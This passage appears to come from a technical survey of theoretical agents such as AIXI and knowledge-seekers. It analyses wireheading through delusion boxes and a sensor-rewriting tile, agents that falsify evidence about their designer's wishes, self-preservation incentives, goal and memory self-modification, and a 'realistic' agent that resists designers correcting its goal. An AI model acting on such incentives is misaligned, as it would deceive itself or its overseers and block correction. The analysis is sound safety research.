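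The proof extends to long plans. For any plan that uses the box, there is another in which the agent leaves its observations alone, works out what the box would have shown, and takes the same ordinary actions. At every future step, this agent knows at least as much about the environment as the one using the box. So if the discount weights never increase, the plan without the box is worth at least as much as the plan with it.

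The inequality shows that KL-KSA can't gain by using the box, but it doesn't show that the agent must lose by using it. When KL-KSA has nothing left to learn, it values uninformative observations from the box as much as real observations of the environment, so it may choose either.

### A tile that rewrites the sensors

Aslanides built a wireheading test into the AIXIjs maze. One tile permanently changes the agent's sensors so that every percept contains the largest reward the software can handle, about 10¹⁶. The dispenser, the only other source of positive reward, gives 100. In the run Aslanides describes, a Bayesian reward-seeker searches for the dispenser as usual until the tile comes within its six-step planning horizon, then heads straight for the tile. After that, every action gives the maximum reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

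The thesis reports this test only for the reward-seeker, but the inequality suggests that a KL-KSA that knew what the tile did would avoid it until it had found the dispenser. The agent can recognize the dispenser only by its reward, and stepping on the tile would make finding the dispenser impossible. Finding it would provide 6.6 bits of information if there were 100 equally likely locations.

The tile is a trap for KL-KSA because it permanently affects the agent's sensors. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is less dangerous because the agent can turn it off.

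### What the argument takes for granted

The proof applies to a filter the agent already understands, but an unfamiliar box is part of the environment and may be worth investigating. Suppose KL-KSA programs the box to always show 1 but thinks there is a 50 percent chance the box does nothing. Taking action A with this program running is worth 0.577 bits, because the result provides evidence about both the box and the two hypotheses. With the box off, A is worth 0.531 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore tries the box first.

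If the agent sees a 0, it knows that the box does not work. If it sees a 1, its belief that the box works rises to 2/3. Another test of the box is then worth only 0.171 bits, while turning the box off and repeating A is worth 0.498 bits, so it goes back to the unfiltered results. It might experiment for longer with a more complicated box.

The agent must also interpret filtered observations correctly. If it updates its beliefs as if every percept were genuine, even when its planner accounts for the box being on, it can raise its score without learning anything. Two false 1s from action A would raise its confidence in H₁ from 50 percent to 98.8 percent and give it a score of 0.905 bits, while two trials with the box off would give it an expected 0.742 bits. It would therefore choose the false results and become confident in H₁ even if H₂ were true.

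A correctly built KL-KSA does not have this weakness, because it uses the same model to plan and to learn. If every candidate predicts that the box will show a 1, seeing the 1 does not change the agent's beliefs. Practical systems often use separate components for prediction, learning and scoring, so they would need some other way to keep these consistent.

Orseau's intuition also depends on the agent having unlimited computation, which lets it know what its own program will display. A real agent could program the box to show the output of a long calculation that it has not had time to do itself. A Shannon agent with limited computation might find this output surprising at every step, even though it wrote the program.

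Limited agents can have good reasons to filter their observations. A person who wears headphones to read in a noisy room gives up some information about the room and learns more from the book. The ideal agent never needs to do this, because it can process everything at once.

The argument for long plans assumes, as Ring and Orseau do, that the inner environment has no access to the box's program. Without that assumption, KL-KSA may block its own senses for a few steps to gain much more information later, for example by putting on a blindfold if a guard lets only blindfolded visitors into an archive.

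Finally, the argument assumes that the agent's memory and beliefs stay intact. An agent that could edit them could raise its score in ways that do not involve its senses.

### Utility based on a model of the world

In the delusion box arguments, the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker all get their utility from their observations, so they can raise it by changing those observations. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the state of the world in that model. For example, an agent whose utility depends on winning a chess game could not raise it by changing the picture it sees of the board.

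Hibbard tested the idea on a small example. The environment has three hidden on/off variables, s, r and v. They follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step s takes the wrong value with probability 0.01. The agent observes s and v but not r, and it can replace both observations with values of its own choice. Its utility is 1 whenever one part of its action matches r.

Because r always takes the previous value of s, an agent that watches s can match r every time. If the agent replaces its observations, it has to extrapolate the pattern, and errors in s affect later values of all three variables. After 100 steps, its best guess about r is right only about 66 percent of the time. False observations can't directly improve its score, so it has no reason to give up the accuracy it gets from watching s.

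This is a counterexample to Orseau's suggestion that only a knowledge-seeker has a goal it cannot fake, at least if faking means changing one's own observations. It also weakens Ring and Orseau's conclusion that the other agents have no inherent interest in their environment. The goal-seeker uses the box because its designer defined the goal in terms of observations, and a goal about the state of the world would not have this flaw.

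The two remedies give an agent different reasons to keep its senses intact. KL-KSA values the information they provide for its own sake, whereas Hibbard's agent values information only as a means to something else, so it may not object to false observations once its task no longer depends on what it sees.

Model-based utility is harder to specify. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that it requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger even without wireheading. Everitt and Hutter point out that someone also has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be impossible to read if the agent is a neural network. They add that some utility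 functions directly favor self-delusion, because the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors.

KL-KSA avoids this difficulty because its utility depends only on the weights of its candidates, whatever those candidates describe. But its designer can't use that utility to give it a task. Hibbard considers knowledge-seekers too specialized to solve the general problem, and looks for a method that works for agents with many purposes.

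An agent could instead learn its purpose from evidence, but then it would again have an incentive to falsify that evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that is unsure what its designer wants. It assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is bad (utility −1) and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is good (utility 1). A neutral result has utility 0 under both hypotheses.

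If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, the false reward appears to prove that losing is good. The agent calculates that this plan has a value of 1, so it prefers the plan to a neutral result. It has the same fault as the knowledge-seeker that trusts false percepts, since it knows how to produce the reward but still treats it as evidence.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing an action only if two predictions of the reward agree: the agent's forecast of what its sensor will report, and the reward it should expect given its beliefs about the designer's wishes. In the example, the rigged sensor is certain to report 1, but the agent's beliefs give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule excludes the action. Losing then has a value of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral result.

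Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, no action can change the agent's expected beliefs about what its designer wants. In a toy experiment with 20 states and rewards between −3 and 3, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with a false reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer interactions to future work.

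Knowledge-seeking could also be a stage in building an agent with another purpose. Hibbard's agent must learn its environment before its model-based utility takes effect, and Hibbard suggests Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility as one possible goal for this training period.

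## Agents whose code can be changed or destroyed

The delusion box changes what an agent observes but not its program. In a real machine the program is also physical, and the machine itself or something nearby may rewrite or erase it. Orseau and Ring studied this problem in two stages. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the agent can rewrite its own code and the environment can read it. In the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also write the code. The knowledge-seeking agent gives up its intelligence in the first paper and protects it in the second, in both cases to learn more.

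### An agent that can rewrite itself

Orseau and Ring divide the agent into its code and an executor. The code is a short text, perhaps tens of kilobytes long, that exists in the real world and can change. The executor is imaginary and outside the world, and it runs the code instantly, even if the calculation is infinite. At each step, the executor runs the current code on the history and produces an action a and the code c that it will run at the next step.

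An ordinary planner assumes that it will make all its own future decisions. A self-modifying agent has to predict what its successor would do, so the value of choosing action a and code c is

v(h, a, c) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) · [ γ · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′)) ], summed over all observations o

Here ρ(o | h, a) is the probability that the agent assigns to observation o, γ is the discount weight, and h′ is the history after that observation. The term c(h′) is the action and code that the new program would choose next. The agent still evaluates outcomes with its current utility function u, so it has no reason to install a program that would make worse choices according to u.

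Orseau and Ring argue that such an agent may never need to change its code. If a better program exists within the length limit, the agent can work out what that program would do and do the same. It can also imitate a very simple program if simple behavior is advantageous.

Copying is no longer enough when the environment can read the agent's code, because the agent's percepts may depend on which program it is running as well as on what it does.

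### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring introduce the problem with a story in which a famous scientist, whom you trust completely, offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone. There is a small chance that the operation will go wrong. For an artificial agent, accepting this "Simpleton Gambit" means replacing its code with a program that takes action 0 at every step and never changes again.

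The reward-seeker is told that a simpleton will receive a reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of r without the operation, it accepts once the probability it assigns to the offer being genuine exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This is the same threshold as for the delusion box.

A reward-seeker that always refuses the offer does badly where the offer is genuine. One that accepts a false offer may never receive any reward, and it can no longer look for something better. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeker of this kind can be optimal in all environments.

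The usual test of optimality compares a learning agent with an informed agent that has the same history. If the learning agent has turned itself into a simpleton, the informed agent has too, so the two act identically from then on and the learning agent passes. Orseau and Ring therefore abandoned this test and compared the learning agent with a hypothetical informed agent that took the same actions but kept its code. They found no standard that was free of problems.

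The offer differs from agent to agent, because each one needs a different temptation:

| Agent | What the environment provides to a simpleton | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The maximum reward at every step | Accepts |
| Goal-seeker | The only way to reach the goal | Accepts, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeker | Observations that are easy to predict | Accepts if it knows the environment; unclear if it is still learning |
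| Knowledge-seeker | Complex observations, where other agents get simple ones | Accepts |
| Survival agent | Nothing can tempt it | Refuses |

The goal-seeker tries other methods first. As they fail, it rules out the environments in which it could succeed without the operation, and it accepts once environments that require the operation make up more than half of its remaining belief. The learning prediction-seeker is a harder case because it makes only a limited number of errors even if it refuses. By the time it understands the offer, it may already predict so well that the operation would help it little.

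The survival agent's only goal is that its code stays unchanged. An offer of maximum utility in return for changing its code contradicts itself.

The knowledge-seeker accepts because it runs out of other things to learn. As long as it refuses, it learns whatever it can with its code intact. Eventually, no plan other than accepting could lower ρ(h), the total starting weight of the candidates that still fit the history, by more than some small amount ε. Accepting could still lower it by more than ε, provided the agent cannot yet predict what a simpleton would see.

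The same reasoning applies to KL-KSA. Suppose it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and learns r bits per step from its own experiments, while a simpleton will receive 1 bit per step if the offer is genuine. Assume both rates last long enough to treat as constant. Ignoring what the agent would learn about the offer itself, refusing is worth 10r bits and accepting is worth 10p, where p is the probability it assigns to the offer being genuine. It therefore accepts when p is greater than r. At r = 0.5, p must be above 50 percent, but at r = 0.01, just over 1 percent is enough. A reward-seeker's ordinary reward need not fall in this way, so its threshold can stay high.

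This bargain is odd because a simpleton does not update any beliefs. The utility −ρ(h) depends only on the history and the starting weights, so it keeps rising as informative observations arrive, even if the program now running cannot interpret them. If the utility counted only what the current code could infer from the history, the simpleton's observations would add no utility and the knowledge-seeker would have no reason to accept.

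### When the environment can write the code

In the second paper, Ring and Orseau make the code part of both the action and the observation. The agent's action now has three components: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and the code c′ that it proposes to run next. The observation has two components, an ordinary observation o″ and the code c that the executor will actually run. The value of an action becomes

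v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o″, c | h, a) · [ γ · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′)) ], summed over all pairs of o″ and c

The agent chose c in the earlier formula, but here it has to predict c along with the rest of its next observation. The environment may return the agent's proposed code, a simpleton's code, or nothing that can run. Such an agent is mortal in Ring and Orseau's sense because it can lose the ability to pursue its utility.

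If the executor that runs an agent's code is outside the world, nothing in the world can slow the executor down or switch it off, even when the code can be changed. No real machine has this protection. Orseau and Ring (2012) removed it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* by describing an agent that the environment computes, within the environment's limits of time and space.

An environment that can read the agent's code might also contain a second machine running that code. As noted earlier, the agent's candidate environments may not include ones with other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this problem for AIXI.

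### The survival agent

The survival agent has a utility of 1 at each step when its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeker, it gives equal weight to each of the next m steps. It has some reason to explore, because an agent that understands its environment can avoid more dangers.

Statement 5 of the second paper is that this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's code alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step, after which the environment restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward because the agent loses one step of utility each time it takes action 0.

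Once the agent believes strongly enough that it is in this environment, it never tries action 0 again. Action 1 seems to give the highest possible utility at every step, so the agent has little to gain from experimenting. Like AIXI, it would never find out if action 0 later opened a shelter or revealed an approaching danger.

Ring and Orseau expect that in most environments the survival agent will not use the delusion box, because false observations do not help it foresee threats to its code. An environment that altered the code of any agent not using the box would be an exception.

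### When a reward-seeker becomes a survival agent

Statement 6 is that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to an optimal survival agent. While its code is intact, the reward-seeker programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step, and if it loses its code, the reward stops. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is the original, and the survival agent's utility is defined the same way.

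This equivalence depends on several special assumptions. The agent knows the true environment. Its code can only be the original or one particular simpleton, which sets the box to report 0 forever. The ordinary part of the observation can carry all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward, so the agent can falsify its reward without losing information about anything that might threaten it.

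This result depends mostly on the restriction to two programs. Suppose the environment could also install a one-line program that sets the box to report 1 forever, which is the Simpleton Gambit again. The survival agent would resist this replacement, but the reward-seeker would accept it if nothing later interfered with the box, because a reward-seeker protects its code only when losing the code would reduce its reward.

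Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that a learning reward-seeker will behave similarly and come to match the survival agent in the limit. They do not prove this.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict that the reward-seeker avoids, because they can't observe the real environment while using the box. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. If working toward the real goal is dangerous, it may prefer the false one. The prediction-seeker needs information to survive, but gathering it means making prediction errors, which the agent wants to avoid.

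### Intact code as a means to knowledge

The knowledge-seeker has a reason to protect its code, because it must stay intact to keep choosing its experiments intelligently. But it can't set the delusion box once and then only protect its code, because no setting gives it an unlimited supply of utility. The optimal knowledge-seeker therefore "cannot be reduced to a survival agent" (Statement 7).

Ring and Orseau argue this using a surprise-seeking agent in place of the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent that has lost its code receives only a constant, predictable input, so a surprise proves that the code is intact. An intact agent may still predict its next observation correctly and receive a utility of 0.

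The gap between the two utilities is large. The earlier limit on surprises means that a surprise-seeker can score at most 20 points in its lifetime in a deterministic environment whose starting weight is 2⁻²⁰, while a survival agent in a harmless world scores a point at every step.

Unlike the substitute's utility, the real knowledge-seeker's utility, −ρ(h), records everything the history has ruled out so far. If the agent has reduced ρ(h) to 0.001 and then loses its code, its score stays at −0.001 even if every later observation is predictable. The real knowledge-seeker can therefore score well after losing its code, or poorly while its code is intact. This makes Statement 7 even better supported for the real knowledge-seeker than for the substitute, although Ring and Orseau do not make this argument.

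The knowledge-seeker values its code only as a means of learning, so it protects the code only when it expects to learn more by doing so. Suppose it learns r bits per step, discounts by 0.9 per step, and runs a fixed risk at each step of losing its code and learning nothing more. It can spend one step removing this risk permanently, but it learns nothing during that step. If the risk is 1 percent, continuing to learn is worth 9.17r and protecting itself first is worth 8.91r, so it continues. If the risk is 2 percent, the values are 8.47r and 8.82r, so it protects itself. A survival agent would protect itself at any risk above zero, because a step without learning does not reduce its utility.

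This calculation depends on the assumption that a destroyed agent will receive only uninformative observations. The Simpleton Gambit reverses this assumption by giving the most informative observations to an agent that has given up its code, so the knowledge-seeking agent gives up its code.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes a similar objection to agents that maximize the entropy of their future states and actions. These agents stay alive in simulations because death is modeled as a state with no available actions, and therefore low entropy. But when a physical agent breaks up, it merges with its surroundings and entropy rises, so death ought to attract such agents unless their designers build in a boundary between the agent and its environment. A Shannon agent has the same weakness if it expects noise to fill its history after its code is gone. KL-KSA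 might give up its code for an informative stream, but not for noise it already recognizes as noise.

### Death as missing probability

The universal prior already contains something that resembles death: the probability that goes missing when a program stops producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, read the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

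L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ξ(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e

If no percept arrives, the agent has no new history to act on, so it takes no further actions. Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-seeker, ending this way has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with a safe action that yields a reward of 1 and a perilous action that yields a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards after the interaction ends count as zero and the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the perilous one has a value of 2/3.

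Subtracting 3 from both rewards lowers the value of the safe plan to −2 but that of the perilous plan only to −1/3, because a dead agent no longer collects negative rewards. The perilous plan therefore ranks higher. In an environment that never ends, the same change would lower the value of every plan by 3 and leave the ranking unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and another action has positive value, and seeks death if rewards are always negative.

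A knowledge-seeker has no rewards, but the position of zero on its utility scale matters just as much. Ring and Orseau's utility, −ρ(h), lies between −1 and 0, so if a history that ends counts as 0, death has higher utility than anything the agent could learn. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use 1 − ρ(h) instead, which makes death the worst outcome. If no probability is missing, the two versions rank all plans identically.

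Shannon utility is never negative, so a Shannon agent has no reason to seek death to avoid negative utility. For KL-KSA, zero utility naturally means learning nothing. Death is therefore as bad as being trapped in an empty cell, and KL-KSA avoids both as long as it expects to learn more elsewhere.

KL-KSA expects to learn less from a lever that might kill it than from one that might seal it in the cell. Pulling the cell lever, which had an even chance of sealing the agent in, was worth 1 bit because the agent would learn the answer in either case. If the lever kills instead, the agent learns the answer only if it survives, so the expected gain is half a bit. With a discount factor of 0.9, KL-KSA avoids the deadly lever as long as its other experiments yield more than about 0.09 bits per step, compared with 0.18 for the cell lever.

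The normalization that Leike and Hutter use for entropy-seeking agents would remove this caution, because a normalized mixture always predicts another percept. If the missing probability is the chance of death, an agent using the normalized mixture cannot predict its own death and would treat the deadly lever as harmless.

Even without normalization, an agent that survives comes to believe that it is safe. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with an otherwise identical one without the danger. Each time the agent survives a step with a chance L of death, the odds in favor of the risky environment are multiplied by 1 − L. If L is 1 percent, the odds fall to 37 percent of their starting value after 100 steps and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Only the agent's own death could raise the odds, and the agent never observes it.

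"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that under the universal prior, an agent's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the path it takes, however dangerous that path is. The proof is about the agent's beliefs and holds for any sequence of actions, so it also applies to a knowledge-seeking agent with this prior. Such an agent would gradually stop guarding against familiar dangers it had happened to survive.

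KL-KSA may try an untested action even if it believes the action is probably fatal. An AIXI that believes a cliff is deadly, by contrast, stays away from it and can keep that belief forever. If KL-KSA is 99 percent sure that jumping is fatal, the expected information from a jump is 0.01 · log₂ 100, or about 0.066 bits. With the same discount factor, it jumps once its other experiments yield less than about 0.007 bits per step, unless it can settle the question more safely.

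Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that receives them would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. A designer could do the same with KL-KSA by subtracting, say, 0.05 bits from its utility at every step. The agent would then prefer death once it expected to learn less than 0.05 bits from each remaining step.

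All of this assumes that missing probability represents death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does. A program that stops producing output may just make no prediction about what comes next, and they propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. Their rule considers every way of assigning that probability to possible futures and uses the one with the lowest expected utility, though they do not claim that this pessimism is justified.

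In the example, the worst future after the interaction ends still gives the lower reward at every step. The perilous plan then has a value of 4/3 with the original rewards and −5/3 after the subtraction, so it is better than the safe plan in both cases. For a knowledge-seeker with the Square utility, the worst future is one where it learns as little as possible. Adding a constant to the utility no longer changes the agent's choices, so −ρ(h) and 1 − ρ(h) lead to the same behavior, and the agent gains nothing by ending its history.

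## Agents that can rewrite their goal, memory or beliefs

A knowledge-seeking agent with intact code may still be able to edit the data its code uses: the function that defines its goal, the record of its past, and the weights it gives to candidate environments. Each edit could raise the agent's score without the agent learning anything. Whether the agent makes the edit depends on how it values a future in which it has changed.

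### Three ways to value a changed goal

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that takes an ordinary action at each step and also chooses the utility function it will use from then on. They let it make any such change at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do. Let u be the present utility function, u′ the new one, and h′ the history after the next percept. The value of taking action a and installing u′ has three possible definitions:

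Hedonistic: v(h, a, u′) = E[ u′(h′) + γ · v(h′, what the present policy would choose) ]

Ignorant: v(h, a, u′) = E[ u(h′) + γ · v(h′, what the present policy would choose) ]

Realistic: v(h, a, u′) = E[ u(h′) + γ · v(h′, what the new policy would choose) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function and assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent, like the one in Orseau and Ring's 2011 model of self-modification, also uses its present utility function but predicts what its modified self would do.

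Suppose a knowledge-seeker has four deterministic candidate environments, each with weight 1/4, and two experiments that each rule out half of the remaining candidates. Its utility is 1 − ρ(h), and its discount factor is 0.9. It is about to run one experiment, and at the same time it can install a new utility function that scores every history 1.

If it keeps its goal, it scores 1/2 at this step and 3/4 at every later one, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 · 7.5 = 7.25. If it installs the new function, it no longer has any reason to run the other experiment. Assuming that it never does, the three definitions give these values:

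| Definition | Keep the goal | Install the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7.25 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Realistic | 7.25 | 5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal. Utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and installing the constant function always achieves that maximum. A knowledge-seeking goal alone therefore does not stop a hedonistic agent from replacing that goal. Orseau's point that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge still holds, but a hedonistic agent can switch to a goal that does not require new knowledge.

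A Square agent that already knows a lot has little incentive to modify itself, because its score per step is close to 1. For KL-KSA, the incentive grows with time, because the information available per step tends to zero while a constant score does not fall.

An ignorant agent has no motive either to change its goal or to avoid changing it. The planners in the earlier exploration theorems would be ignorant if someone ran them on a machine they could alter, because they assume they will make all their own future decisions. A knowledge-seeker of this kind may be in more danger than a reward-seeker, since it tries unfamiliar controls to find out what they do, and one of them might overwrite its goal.

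Only the realistic agent is safe under self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function, along the history that actually occurs. This is because the agent values a successor that might choose badly less than an unchanged one. Hibbard had shown earlier that some optimal policy does not modify itself, while the new theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

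The theorem permits changes that do no harm by the original standard, and a knowledge-seeker can have many such changes available. Once the agent in the example has run both experiments, its score stays at 3/4 whatever it does, so it loses nothing by adopting a different goal. KL-KSA also loses nothing by changing its goal when it has nothing left to learn. Under the universal prior, however, some doubt usually remains, so it has a slight reason to keep seeking knowledge.

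The proof also assumes that percepts do not depend on the agent's modifications. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption, so even a realistic knowledge-seeker may accept it.

A realistic agent also has drawbacks. It resists designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal. If it seeks reward, it may also remove any exploration its designers added beyond what its expected reward justifies. BayesExp and Inq could remove their borrowed curiosity in this way during the steps on which they seek reward, but KL-KSA has no similar reason to remove its own.

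### The forgetting loop

In this model the agent can change its goal or its policy, but its beliefs change only through ordinary learning. An agent that can also edit its memory has another way to raise its score, which is to forget something and learn it again.

An illustration, not taken from published results, uses the experiment in which action A returns 1 with probability 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂. An agent with weights of 1/2 takes A once and gains 0.531 bits. It then erases the result, resets its weights to 1/2 and takes A again. If the reset doesn't reduce its score, the agent scores 5.31 bits in ten rounds, even though there is only 1 bit to learn and it never has more than 0.531 bits of it at once.

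If the rise in uncertainty counts as a loss, each reset costs 0.531 bits and the loop earns nothing. Discounting makes each loss count slightly less than the gain before it, but the agent still does better by remembering. Under geometric discounting, the gains and losses add up to

Ent₀ − (1 − γ) · (Ent₁ + γ · Ent₂ + γ² · Ent₃ + …)

where Entₖ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs after step k. Forgetting raises the later entropies and so lowers the total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that alternates between A and a reset scores 0.28 bits, while one that takes A twice and keeps both results expects 0.72.

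Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives as its reward the fall in its world model's loss on a fixed, sealed test:

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the loss. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the first loss and the last. The idea of rewarding an agent for improving its model is older. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes a curiosity reward for actions that reveal new regularities in the agent's growing history. Such a reward avoids the forgetting loop only if it subtracts as much for a decline as it adds for an equal improvement.

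A penalty for lost certainty sometimes also applies to genuine learning. Observing a 0 after a 1 incurs a penalty of 0.531 bits, the same as a reset. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) separates the two cases by defining forgetting as a loss of information from the learner's earlier state, and warns that measures based on changes of belief can misclassify ordinary updates as forgetting. The penalty still doesn't discourage experiments, because their expected gain is never negative, whereas a planned reset is a certain loss.

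The agent could avoid the loop without a penalty by scoring each result by what it adds to everything the agent has ever observed, remembered or not. Ten results of A would then be worth less than 1 bit in total. But this requires a record that the agent cannot erase.

Neither remedy stops an agent from making itself falsely certain. If it sets the weight of H₁ to 1, the entropy of its beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0 and it scores 1 bit without any evidence. Testing its predictions would expose the edit. With weights of 1/2, the agent's predictions for A have an expected logarithmic loss of 1 bit. If it becomes certain of H₁ while both hypotheses are in fact equally likely, the expected loss rises to 1.74 bits.

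The distinction between hedonistic and realistic agents therefore applies to beliefs as well as goals. An agent can gain from deceiving itself if it values the confidence it will have, but it cannot expect to gain if it uses its present beliefs to judge how accurate its future predictions will be.

### Memory that the environment can alter

The environment may also edit an agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) study an environment that supplies the agent's entire remembered history at every step and can falsify it. The first agents they consider do not know this and plan as if the history were true.

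A deterministic agent can detect some false memories by recomputing what it would have done after each recorded observation. If the record contains a different action, the record is false. But an environment can tamper with the agent's memory and still pass this check. For example, it might interact without tampering for ten steps, delete the last five from the agent's memory, change the last remaining observation, and repeat. After 1,000 steps, the agent would remember about 500, all with actions consistent with its policy, and the environment would have altered its memory about 100 times.

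An agent with a reliable clock can detect this trick because the record is too short. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still deceive a reward-seeker or a prediction-seeker infinitely often. Their example combines a world in which the agent always observes 0 with one in which it always observes 1. Once the agent's behavior in both worlds has become computable, the environment can compute what the agent would have done in each. It then switches the agent's memory back and forth between a complete history of 0s and a complete history of 1s, each with the right length and the right actions.

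They argue that an environment can do this to a knowledge-seeker only finitely many times, because a convincing forgery requires predicting what the agent would have done. Suppose some program could predict the agent's actions forever. Then a second computable environment would match the true one as long as the agent behaved as predicted, and differ if it did anything else. The agent would never find out which environment it was in, which would contradict Orseau's theorem that it learns the results of untaken actions.

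Orseau and Ring present this as an argument, not a proof. They note that an environment might still turn a genuine history into a false one by a simple rule, without predicting anything. The argument also depends on a list of candidates that includes the second environment. An agent with a short list can run out of things to test, and its behavior then becomes predictable if it breaks ties by a fixed rule. Even for the ideal agent, "finitely many" does not limit the damage, because a single forged history could persuade it that a trap leads to an archive.

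A deterministic policy such as AIXI's can be optimal when the agent's memory is secure, but sometimes no deterministic policy is optimal when the environment can alter that memory. Orseau and Ring prove this with an environment that keeps returning the agent to the same memory state and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the one it took at step 2. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never receives a reward. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin earns an average of 1/2 per step.

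Without an intact memory, the agent can't notice the pattern and change its action, so only chance can make it behave differently. The theorem is about reward, but the environment could also show something new whenever the action differs, and a deterministic knowledge-seeker without an intact memory would never see it.

An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a harder problem, since it cannot be sure what it has done or even how many steps have passed. It has to ask how probable its present memory state m is under each candidate environment. For environments that ignore the agent's actions, Orseau and Ring propose

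P(m) = Σ w(ν) · Σ γₜ · ν(memory is m at step t), summed over all environments ν and steps t

with discount weights γₜ that add up to 1. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that always produces m gives it a probability of 1, and one that produces it only at step 3 gives it 1/8. The odd result is that the agent's beliefs depend on how much it cares about each step, although a different set of weights could be used.

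Actions make the problem circular, because the agent must work out what it would have done in past states it does not remember, and its behavior in those states depends on its expectations about the present one. The proposed solution averages over all possible action sequences of each length, but Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. The difficulty affects a knowledge-seeker's goal itself, because information gain is defined by changes in beliefs, and these beliefs depend on an arbitrary choice of probabilities.

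### Changing the list of hypotheses

An agent could also change which hypotheses it can consider. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner can do this and still learn reliably. Their learner predicts labels from examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It accepts a change to itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility.

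Suppose the learner classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A higher degree can always fit the existing data at least as well, but if the degree can grow without limit, a good fit no longer shows that the learner has found a real pattern.

The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of hypotheses can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can have a learning guarantee that holds for every distribution if and only if the set of all hypotheses it could ever adopt has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately is not enough, because the union of many small families can have an infinite VC dimension.

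Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new hypotheses must belong to a family whose size was limited in advance, and the error on separate validation data must fall by more than a fixed amount τ plus a margin for sampling error. Each accepted change then very probably reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30 percent, the best achievable is 10 percent and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten changes. These conditions protect the learner only while it cannot rewrite them, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem.

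Moving a learner to different hardware can provably destroy its ability to learn. Some problems are learnable on an ordinary computer but not on a machine with a fixed, finite memory, even if the family of hypotheses stays small.

None of this transfers directly to a knowledge-seeker, which chooses its own experiments instead of receiving independent examples. The universal prior also covers a family of hypotheses with no capacity limit. The guarantees still hold because they depend on the environment. The agent has at most K(μ) bits to learn, and K(μ) is larger for more complicated environments. Wang and colleagues instead require a single sample size that is sufficient in every case.

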